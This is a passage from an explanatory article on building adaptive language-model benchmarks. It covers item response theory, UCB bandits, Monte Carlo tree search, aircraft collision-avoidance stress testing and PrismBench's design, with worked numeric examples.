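# Generating benchmarks adaptively by tree search to find each model's weak spots

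## Fixed tests, adaptive tests and the search methods behind them

A benchmark is a collection of items, each made up of a question or task and the reference answer or tests used to mark it. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning that every model gets the same items, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. In an adaptive test, each answer helps decide which item comes next. The most ambitious adaptive tests use a search algorithm from game-playing programs to direct the questions towards areas where the model fails, and a second model writes new items as the test runs.

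A fixed benchmark gives every model the same test, so their scores can be compared, and anyone can rerun it. It becomes less useful when models get very good at it or when it gets into their training data.

### Saturation and contamination

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when statistics can no longer separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest level that any model reaches in practice. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a current example. Vals AI's leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (September 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is 0.75 percentage points, or about one and a half questions. A score near 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, twice that gap. Vals AI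 has stopped running the test on new models.

Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on the exponent their index uses to discount the size of each test set. When they changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. They also point out that saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. Even then, a saturated benchmark is of little use for finding weaknesses, because few failures remain to study and many of those may come from faults in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them.

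Contamination means that a benchmark's items or answers have entered a model's training data, so the score partly reflects recall. This was OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later reported that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests that a harder fixed test does not stay difficult for long.

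Leakage can extend well beyond scattered tasks. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers showed base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one test question. They let each model keep writing past its answer and counted the other test items it reproduced word for word, answers included. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models tested. This penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked problems unaided, but it lowered the averages of two of the other three models by only 1.3 and 1.5 points.

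### Three ways to pick the next item

Suppose a teacher wants to know which parts of arithmetic a pupil struggles with. The teacher can draw exercises at random from a workbook, look at each answer before choosing the next exercise from it, or write new exercises based on the pupil's answers. For example, if the pupil makes two mistakes in long multiplication, the teacher can write a third problem with more carrying.

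The target model is the language model being tested. The generator is the model that writes new items during the search, and the verifier is the program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. A probe is one item given to the target model and marked. The budget is the number of probes the tester can run or the amount of money they can spend.

Drawing test items from a fixed pool without regard to earlier answers is a form of random probing. It gives a fair estimate of a model's average score but finds mistakes slowly, because a model that passes 95% of the items fails only about one probe in twenty. Choosing items adaptively from the pool makes better use of a limited number of probes. However, the adaptive test can't include items outside the pool, and if the pool has leaked, the test uses leaked items too.

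Writing new items in response to results gets around both limits, at least in part. A new item cannot be in an existing model's training data, unless the generator has reproduced an old benchmark question it memorised, and the items can get harder as models improve. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, did this for translation and factual questions. For each probe, their system picks a topic and has a language model with a search engine fetch a text on it or write a question from what it finds. The system then scores how badly the target models do and uses the results so far to choose the next topic. They argue that human intuition is a poor guide to which topics are hard, since a model may do well on Baroque music theory but badly on concrete masonry, whose vocabulary is rare in training data. Because no one has vetted the new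 items, an apparent failure may be the result of a bad question.

### Adaptive choice and the one-parameter model

Adaptive choice from a pool comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities with tests. It rests on item response theory, which predicts the result of each single item. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ minus the item's difficulty $b$:

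$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance $P$ of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% at three units. An item that the target model passes about half the time is called a boundary item, and such items are the most useful for measuring ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the information in one answer is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 for a boundary item and about 0.05 for an item with a 95% chance of success, so an answer to the boundary item gives about five times as much information.

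Computerized adaptive testing uses a model's answers so far to choose the next item. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to medical questions. The test starts with a random item and re-estimates the model's ability after every answer. It then picks the unused item that is most informative at the estimated ability, and stops when it meets a preset criterion. The baseline draws items at random from the same bank.

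The loop requires a difficulty estimate for each item before it starts. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) therefore has two phases. The calibration phase estimates every question's difficulty from the answers of many earlier test-takers, and the scoring phase evaluates the new one. Calibration takes enough work that Balkır and colleagues put the break-even point for their own method at roughly 70 model evaluations per dataset. A newly written item has no answer history, so a test that generates its items must either rely on the generator's estimate of difficulty or measure difficulty by trying the items on models.

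Language models have many weak spots, but the one-parameter model can't represent them. It gives each test-taker a single number, and a higher number means a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals on a reasoning benchmark differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deduction with three objects. A test that aims to estimate overall ability would correctly rate the two as roughly equal, so finding Smaug's weakness with adjectives requires a test with a different goal.

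### Decisions, bandits and the UCB rule

The usual way to write down such a goal is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define it by four parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- the actions available in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another;
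- a reward, the number received on reaching a state by an action.

For the teacher, the state could be the record of exercises and answers so far, and an action could be the choice of the next exercise. The transition is the change in the record after each answer. The reward could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, because the teacher is looking for mistakes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. Transitions in a model test are usually random, because a language model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

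A bandit is a much simpler problem, in which one chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown until tried. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. Xu and colleagues treat each topic as an arm and each probe as one pull. Every bandit problem involves a trade-off between returning to the best option so far and trying others. In testing, always returning to the topic with the most failures so far may miss one where the target model does worse, while continuing to sample every topic wastes probes on those the model handles well.

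The UCB rule (for "upper confidence bound") is a standard compromise. It picks the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus for having been tried seldom:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{r}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the tester has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries across all options, and $c$ is a constant that scales the bonus. An option's bonus shrinks as $n_a$ rises and grows slowly while the tester tries other options.

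For example, a search might cover two areas, long multiplication (A) and fractions (B), with a reward of 1 per failure and $c = 1$. The target model has failed 6 of 10 probes in A and 0 of 2 in B.

| | Failures / probes | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after 12 probes | 6 / 10 | 0.600 | 0.498 | 1.098 |
| B, after 12 probes | 0 / 2 | 0 | 1.115 | 1.115 |
| A, after 13 probes | 6 / 10 | 0.600 | 0.506 | 1.106 |
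| B, after 13 probes | 0 / 3 | 0 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

B narrowly gets the thirteenth probe, even though the target model hasn't failed there, because two probes give little evidence about an area. The model passes again, so B's bonus drops and A takes the lead. If the model had failed that probe, B would have scored 1.258 and stayed ahead. The choice also depends on the constant, since with $c = 0.5$ A would have received the thirteenth probe instead of B.

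### Monte Carlo tree search

A bandit treats its options as a flat list, but topics usually form a tree. Long multiplication includes multiplication with carrying, which includes carrying across a zero, and a model's errors at one level are a reason to test the level below. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) makes bandit-style choices at every level of such a tree and grows the tree as it searches. The method dates from 2006 and became well known through the board game Go, where, according to Świechowski and colleagues, it raised programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one.

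Each point in the tree is called a node, and each round of the search has four steps. The example continues from the table above.

1. *Selection.* The algorithm starts at the root and moves down, at each level taking the child with the best score, until it reaches a node that it can still extend. In the form for trees that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out, the score is the UCB formula with $N$ as the number of visits to the parent node. In a game the nodes are positions on the board. In a test they are topics or items, and after thirteen probes the rule leads to long multiplication.
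2. *Expansion.* The algorithm adds a child to that node. In a game the rules determine the legal moves. A test has no such rules, so the designer must decide what counts as a move: a narrower topic, a higher level of difficulty, a variation on an earlier item. Say the new node is multiplication with carrying.
3. *Simulation.* A game program plays on from the new position to the end, often with random moves, and records who won. A test has nothing to play out. The generator writes an item for the new node, the target model answers it, and the verifier marks the answer. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS applications outside games, calls this step "evaluation", which is the better name here. Say the target model fails, for a reward of 1.
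4. *Backup*, also called backpropagation. The algorithm adds the result to the new node and to every node above it. Multiplication with carrying now stands at 1 failure in 1 probe, long multiplication at 7 in 11, and the root at 7 in 14.

A tree search for a model's weak spots has no opponent, and the target model is part of the environment. Wei and colleagues likewise note that when MCTS is used to improve a language model's reasoning, it explores sequences of actions without modelling another player.

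MCTS is also an "anytime" algorithm, so the user can stop it at any moment and take the best action found so far, which suits a test with a fixed budget. Game programs use it to choose one good move, but a tester needs to find the failures and the places where they cluster. Because the search deliberately oversamples those places, the root in the example shows a failure rate of 50%, while a plain average of the two areas' rates would be about 32%.

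Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, conclude that tree search works best where a program can check final answers reliably, as in mathematics and coding. They study reasoning rather than testing, but reliable checking matters in adaptive testing too. If the verifier wrongly marks an answer as a failure, the reward directs further probes towards a weakness that may not exist.

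The designer also has to choose what each node represents. Wei and colleagues note that fine-grained nodes guide the search more flexibly but create more branches and require more computation. PrismBench uses coarser nodes, each combining topics with a difficulty level, while each node in ProbeLLM is a single question.

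## Setting up an evaluation as a sequence of decisions

Before running an adaptive test, a tester has to decide what to record about earlier probes, which items may come next, how a result changes the record, what the search should achieve and when it should stop. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, write this down in a form that fits most designs. After $t$ probes, the record is the history

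$$\mathcal{H}_t = \{(x_1, f_1), \dots, (x_t, f_t)\}$$

where $x_i$ is an item and $f_i$ is 1 if the target model failed it and 0 if it passed. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns the history into the next item:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$$

The policy may choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. Random probing is the special case in which these probabilities don't depend on the results. The search ends after at most $T_{\max}$ probes, and the best policy maximizes the expected utility $U$ of the set of failures it finds.

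Most of the judgement goes into $U$. If it simply counts failures, a good policy is to find one weak spot and ask variants of the same question until the budget runs out. Huang and colleagues suggest a cap instead:

$$U = \sum_{k} \min(n_k, m)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of failures in failure mode $k$, and $m$ is the most any one mode can add to the score. With $m = 5$, twenty failures in one mode score 5, while five failures in each of four modes score 20. The score is hard to maximise directly because the tester doesn't know the failure modes until there are failures to group, so Huang and colleagues use it as a guide to the design.

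### Choosing from a fixed pool

The simplest case is the fixed pool, where the goal is usually a precise estimate of overall ability.

Most of these tests use a two-parameter version of item response theory. It adds a discrimination value $a$ to each item, which says how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item's information about a model of ability $\theta$ is then

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

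and the policy again picks the most informative unused item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this rule for safety tests. A boundary item has an information value of 0.25 if $a = 1$ and 1 if $a = 2$. An item with $a = 2$ that the model passes 95% of the time scores only 0.19, so a sharp item at the wrong level is worth less than an ordinary one at the right level.

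Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the results of 102 language models, then tested their method on versions of six other models saved at different stages of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the method used one-fiftieth as many items as random probing, yet it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better and its scores varied less from one saved version to the next.

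They also ran a version that drew items at random but scored them with item response theory, which separates the effect of the scoring from that of choosing items adaptively. The averages below cover all six benchmarks, and lower is better.

| | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in predicted rank** | | | |
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, item response theory | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
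| Adaptive items, item response theory | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Fluctuation during training** | | | |
| Random items, plain accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, item response theory | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, item response theory | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

At 100 items, most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from the scoring, and at 500 items, choosing items adaptively adds almost nothing to that improvement. The scores are steadier mainly because the items are chosen adaptively.

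The number of items saved also depends on what adaptive testing is compared with. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that their system, ATLAS, needs up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used 41 of 5,600 items and estimated ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 to 3, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. But when they converted abilities back into percentages correct, ATLAS needed 30 to 70 items to do about as well as 100 random ones on the three benchmarks in their main comparison, a reduction of 30% to 70%. Balkır and colleagues, who extended adaptive testing to graded scores such as translation quality, used 2% of the items after calibration and improved the rank correlation by 0.13 over random sampling.

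A tester can also learn the policy from past results. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, trained one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward. Their reward is how accurately a second model predicts the target model's results on all the untried items, given its answers so far. With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the learned policy estimated the full score with an average error of 1.3 percentage points. Choosing questions at random gave an error of 1.8 points with the same prediction model and 4.2 points with a plain average.

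A plain average over the items the learned policy chose was off by 5.0 points, worse than with random selection, because those items aren't a representative sample.

All of these methods depend on earlier models' answers. An item that none of the earlier models solved gets the maximum difficulty, and Hofmann and colleagues warn that a stronger new model will quickly reach a set of such items, which can't be distinguished by difficulty. When the ATLAS team calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error in estimated ability on a science benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.126. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from old ones. They add that choosing items one at a time makes the test slower, because the tester can't send all the items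 at once, and makes models harder to compare, because they get different items.

The goal of a search affects which bad items it selects. Hofmann and colleagues' tests of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, against 0.75 for random selection, because mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination. A search that rewards failures tends to select mislabelled items, because a good model will "fail" them every time.

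### When to stop

A test that estimates ability can stop when the estimate is precise enough. ATLAS stops when the standard error falls below a set threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. In one of Hofmann and colleagues' examples, reaching a fixed precision took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies the same idea to repeated attempts. Pilditch's software, built at the UK AI Security Institute, stops testing an item or a task once the range of plausible pass rates is narrow enough, for example five percentage points. In trials with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, this removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts and changed the final score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. To avoid missing rare successes, the software treats the range as five times wider than it is when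 the estimated pass rate is below 1%, and so keeps sampling. This suits tests for dangerous abilities, where a single success matters. Someone looking for weak spots cares about rare failures, and would need the same safeguard near a pass rate of 100%, where the software doesn't apply it.

A search for failures doesn't estimate a single number, so most designs stop when the budget runs out. The budget can be a number of probes, but some items take more computation than others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) weighs each item's information against the number of tokens (word fragments) it uses. This brought the error below 7% with fewer than 50,000 tokens, compared with almost 400,000 for random selection. Choosing items only because they used the fewest tokens didn't work.

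Stopping when the budget runs out also limits what we can conclude from finding no failures. If the target model passes all 20 independent probes in a topic, its failure rate there could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### What a node stands for

When a generator writes new items, the nodes can be topics, as in PrismBench (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, *Prism*, 2025), or questions, as in PROBELLM. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) instead starts from an existing question and makes each node an altered version of it. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tests meeting assistants and chooses between types of reasoning demand, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order.

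| What a node stands for | What it makes easy | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic with a difficulty level | Seeing which areas the search has covered, and comparing models area by area | Differences between items in the same node, and weaknesses outside the list of topics |
| Concrete question | Following a failure to close variants, and checking each result | How much of the subject the search has covered |
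| Altered seed question | Isolating the effect of a change in wording or context | Weaknesses far from the seed questions |
| Type of reasoning demand | Finding a weakness that cuts across subjects | Weaknesses in one subject, and whether two questions really make the same demand |

Broad nodes pool results, which saves probes but can hide specific weaknesses. Suppose the target model has a pass rate of 50% on "recursion, medium difficulty". It might pass each item about half the time, or it might always pass half of the items and always fail the rest, say those with two recursive calls. The node's average is the same in both cases, but only in the second do the failures follow a clear pattern that could help a developer fix them. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to keep the individual items and try each one several times.

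When the nodes are concrete questions, this information is available from the start. But a single question is weak evidence about how the model handles related ones, so the tester must group the failures afterwards to learn what they have in common. Altered seed questions take less work to mark, because the original reference answer still applies as long as the alteration doesn't change the correct answer.

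### When a tree helps

A tree is useful when results on a parent predict results on its children. Suppose a tester has 100 narrow topics in ten groups of ten, and the target model always fails five of the topics and always passes the others. If all five are in the same group, the tester can try three topics from every group and then test the rest of any group with a failure. This has a 92% chance of finding all five, and takes 37 probes when it does. Trying 37 topics at random would find fewer than two of them on average.

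Now suppose the five failing topics are in five different groups. After each failure, the tester probes seven more topics in that group, and the model passes them all. On average, the plan uses about 40 probes and finds 1.5 of the failing topics, while random probing would find two with the same number of probes.

Real benchmarks have some structure to exploit. Active Evaluation Acquisition builds on the observation that a model's results on related questions are strongly correlated. But in that study, grouping questions by the similarity of their text and testing one from each group worked no better than random selection. A tree built on subject matter alone may therefore not group questions that the model fails together. Before building a tree, a tester can compare how often the model fails a child item after failing the parent and after passing it. If the two rates are close, a flat list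 with the UCB rule is simpler and works just as well. Khairy and colleagues use a flat list of reasoning demands.

### Are these really Markov decision processes?

A question in a model test normally changes only what the tester knows. The target model stays the same because its weights are fixed and each probe starts a new conversation. This differs from Go, where each move changes the board.

Majdinasab and colleagues describe their search space as a Markov decision process in which each state is a set of concepts and a difficulty level. They calculate its "transition probabilities" from how often the search has visited each node and how valuable the node seems. But these numbers are a policy, because they describe how the tester chooses the next node, whereas transition probabilities should describe how the environment responds to that choice. The state also leaves out the earlier results,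 even though the tester's choice depends on them.

The formulation works if the state is the whole history, as in the example of the arithmetic teacher and in the Active Evaluation Acquisition study, but this creates an enormous number of states. With only 100 topics, each untested, passed or failed, there are $3^{100}$ possible states, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. No one can solve a problem of that size exactly, so practical designs use shortcuts such as the UCB rule.

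For the same reason, planning ahead helps less than it does in a game. In Go, a weak-looking move can set up a win twenty moves later. In a test of separate questions, the only reason to try an item that the model will probably pass is to learn where to look next. Planning helps more in long conversations and tasks with tools, because an early step can change the situation that the target model faces later.

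### Stress testing aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers used Monte Carlo tree search to look for failures several years before anyone applied it to language models. In their problem, each step does change the situation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account. They searched for near mid-air collisions in tests of prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb, descend or hold their course. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

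With enough bad luck, almost any safety system will fail. The researchers therefore looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each step of a simulated encounter, the search influences what the pilots do when they aren't following a warning: how they turn, climb or change speed. A statistical model built from radar data on US air traffic says how likely each manoeuvre is. The reward at each step is

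$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of manoeuvre $x$ in situation $s$. The distance tells the search whether it is getting closer even before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the total favours plausible sequences. For example, two steps with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to −1.39, while steps of 0.9 and 0.01 add up to −4.71. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is large enough, the search first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one.

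The collision avoidance software came as a compiled program, so the researchers couldn't read or set its internal state. They controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. An action in the tree is a random seed, which determines what happens in the next step, and a node is the list of seeds used so far. To return to a node, the search restarts the encounter and replays those seeds in order.

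There are far too many seeds to try them all from each node. The search adds a new one only while the number of children is below $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. With the researchers' values of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has about 25 children after 100 visits. This technique, called progressive widening, forces the search to return to promising branches. A generator that can write endless new questions poses the same problem, so PROBELLM limits the number of children per node.

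The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison that gave both methods equal computing time, plain random simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried. This shows that directing the search made a large difference, but not that a tree was necessary, because they didn't compare it with other ways of directing the search. They also can't tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or the search missed the failures.

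Several failures had an understandable cause. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a climb instruction sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In encounters with three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received conflicting messages and were told to fly at the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

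Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other didn't, by running two simulators from the same seeds. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 of the positions. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22 positions. The higher count for TCAS agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall. A language model developer could use the same method to find questions that a new version gets wrong and the old one got right.

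### How likely is the question?

The language model designs in the table have no equivalent of $\log p(x \mid s)$. PrismBench's reward for finding weaknesses depends on failed tests, repair attempts and whether the model needed help. PROBELLM counts failures. Khairy and colleagues filter out unnatural questions, such as those that sound like an exam, but every remaining question counts the same, however often people would ask it.

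Leaving out likelihood can steer the search toward topics that cause few failures in actual use. Suppose a target model fails 40% of questions on one topic, which makes up 0.01% of its use, and 4% of questions on another, which makes up 5%. A search that rewards only failures will focus on the first topic, because the model fails ten times as often there. But in a million questions from users, the first topic produces 40 failures and the second produces 2,000.

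To correct for this, the tester could multiply the reward for a failure by the topic's share of use. The aircraft researchers could estimate such shares from radar data. A model's developer may have usage records, but an outside tester often won't. The probability that a language model assigns to a question's text is a poor substitute, because it measures how typical the wording is and is a weak indicator of how many people need the answer.

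Likelihood shouldn't always decide which failures to look for, either. Someone trying to make a model misbehave will pick rare questions on purpose, and some rare failures do great harm. Fixing a rare failure can also cause other problems. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that earlier warnings would prevent some collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres but would also give pilots more unnecessary alerts. A tester who leaves likelihood out of the reward can still record an estimate of it with each failure, so developers can weigh it when deciding what to fix.

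## Searching over topics and difficulty levels: PrismBench

PrismBench tests how well language models write code. Each node in its search tree combines one or more programming concepts, such as recursion or sorting, with one of five difficulty levels, from very easy to very hard. Majdinasab and colleagues released the design in April 2025 under the name Prism, with results for five models. The journal version, *PrismBench* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2026), tests eight models and adds a public leaderboard. The formulas and figures below come from the 2025 version.

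### Writing and marking one problem

PrismBench splits the work at a node among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Challenge Designer first writes a programming problem for the node's concepts and difficulty level, in the style of the website LeetCode. For example, one problem for conditionals and functions at the lowest level is to write a function that takes an integer and returns "Even" or "Odd".

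Two agents then work from the problem description without seeing each other's output. The Problem Solver writes a program, and the Test Generator writes tests for it. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, runs the program against the tests. If any test fails, a repair loop begins:

1. The Problem Solver gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The tests stay the same.
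2. If the last attempt fails, the Problem Fixer gets the problem, the tests and the history of attempts. It can change both the program and the tests.
3. The sandbox runs the repaired version. If it still fails, the node counts as failed.

Three more agents help explain the results. The Test Validator looks for gaps and mistakes in the tests, the Test Error Analyzer sorts failures by cause, and the Solution Pattern Analyzer describes the approach each program takes.

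In the experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote all the problems, the target model wrote the programs, tests and repairs, and GPT-4o analysed the failures. One run therefore covers three skills, but its results mix them together, since a correct program can fail a wrong test that the target model wrote. The difficulty levels depend on GPT-4o mini's estimate of what is hard, and the design has no step for correcting wrong labels.

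### Growing the tree

Majdinasab and colleagues use ten concepts: loops, conditionals, functions, data structures, algorithms, error handling, recursion, sorting, searching and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller, overlapping problems). These can form 1,023 combinations, so with five difficulty levels there are 5,115 possible states. Allowing at most two concepts per node would leave 275.

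The search starts with basic concepts at the lowest level. It can add a child to a node $n$ only if two conditions hold:

$$v(n) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{depth}(n) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $v(n)$ is the node's value, a running average of its rewards. The threshold $\theta$ and the depth limit $d_{\max}$ can differ from phase to phase. With probability $p_e$, the search then combines the node's concepts with those of another node; otherwise it raises the difficulty. For example, "recursion, easy" could lead to "recursion, medium", or it could join "sorting, easy" to produce "recursion and sorting, easy". The combined node has two parents, so the structure isn't strictly a tree.

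### Three phases and two rewards

Phase 1 maps what the target model can do. Its reward is highest when the model solves hard problems without help:

$$R_1 = b \cdot w(d) + p$$

$$p = r_{\text{failed}} P_{\text{failure}} + r_{\text{errors}} P_{\text{error}} + (n_{\text{attempts}} - 1) P_{\text{attempt}} + I_{\text{fixer}} P_{\text{fixer}}$$

The base score $b$ is the reward for solving the problem, and the weight $w(d)$ rises with difficulty. The penalty $p$ depends on the share of tests that the program fails, the share that end in an error, the number of attempts, and whether the Problem Fixer intervened ($I_{\text{fixer}}$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not). Because the formula adds $p$, the four penalty weights must be negative.

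The search looks for weaknesses indirectly, by rewarding success. Only nodes with high values get children, so the search moves up from problems the model can solve to ones it can't. The nodes with low values show where the model got stuck.

Phase 2 returns to those nodes and rewards failure instead:

$$R_2 = \lambda(1 - r_{\text{success}}) + \gamma\, n_{\text{attempts}} + \beta\, I_{\text{fixer}}$$

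where $r_{\text{success}}$ is the share of tests passed and the three Greek letters are weights that the tester sets. This formula has no term for difficulty. Failing a very hard problem earns as much as failing a very easy one, and models fail very hard problems far more often. One of the two ways to expand a node also makes it harder. Both features push the search towards the top difficulty level, although a failure on an easy problem would often be the more surprising discovery.

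In Phase 3, PrismBench takes every node whose value is above another threshold and writes several new problems with the same concepts and difficulty. A model that fails nearly all of them probably has a weakness in that area, while a single failure may be due to the particular problem. This helps with the issue of broad nodes described earlier.

### Following one node

After each visit, the search updates the node's value:

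$$v(n) = v_{\text{prev}}(n) + \alpha\,(r - v_{\text{prev}}(n))$$

Here $r$ is the new reward, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The formula is an average that gives recent rewards more weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest reward counts for half of the value and the one before it for a quarter. Majdinasab and colleagues call this temporal-difference learning, but that reinforcement learning method normally also adds an estimate of what the next state is worth, which this formula leaves out.

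They give no values for the weights, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. The node is "recursion, medium", with these settings:

- Phase 1: $b = 1$ for a solved problem, $w(d) = 3$, an attempt penalty of −0.5 and −1 for each of the other penalties.
- Phase 2: $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$.
- Both phases: $\alpha = 0.5$, and the value starts at zero.

| Phase | Result of the visit | Reward | New value |
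|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved on the second attempt | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | Three attempts and the Problem Fixer all fail, with 4 of 10 tests failing at the end | −2.4 | −0.575 |
| 2 | The same failure again | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Solved on the first attempt | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| 2 | The same failure again | 1.5 | 0.988 |

Phase 1 penalizes the failure by 0.4 for failed tests, 1 for two extra attempts and 1 for using the Problem Fixer. If the threshold for adding a child is 1.5, the node never reaches it and becomes a target for phase 2. Phase 2 rewards the same failure with 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the phase 2 threshold is 0.9, the node qualifies for a child after the last visit.

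With $\alpha = 0.5$, one success cuts the node's value by more than a third. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the value steadier but slower to respond. With $\alpha = 0.1$, three failures in a row, each earning a reward of 1.5, would bring the value to only 0.41.

A tester also has to decide which test results go into the reward. The example uses those from the final run. A sample record in the 2025 paper marks a problem as solved on the second attempt but lists ten passed tests and two failed ones, so the count seems to include the first attempt. Counting both attempts penalises a repaired program twice, once for the failed tests and once for the extra attempt.

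### Choosing the next node

At each branching point, the search usually follows the UCB rule but sometimes picks a child at random. The random choices are meant to prevent one unusually good or bad answer from misleading the search. The 2025 formula for choosing a child is

$$\pi(c \mid n) = \begin{cases} \text{a random child} & \text{with probability } 1 - \epsilon \\ \text{the child with the highest UCB score} & \text{with probability } \epsilon \end{cases}$$

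The formula is the wrong way round. Majdinasab and colleagues call the chance of a random choice "small" and say that a higher $\epsilon$ makes the search more random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, their description implies a random choice 10% of the time, but the formula gives 90%.

The UCB score, extended to nodes with several parents, is

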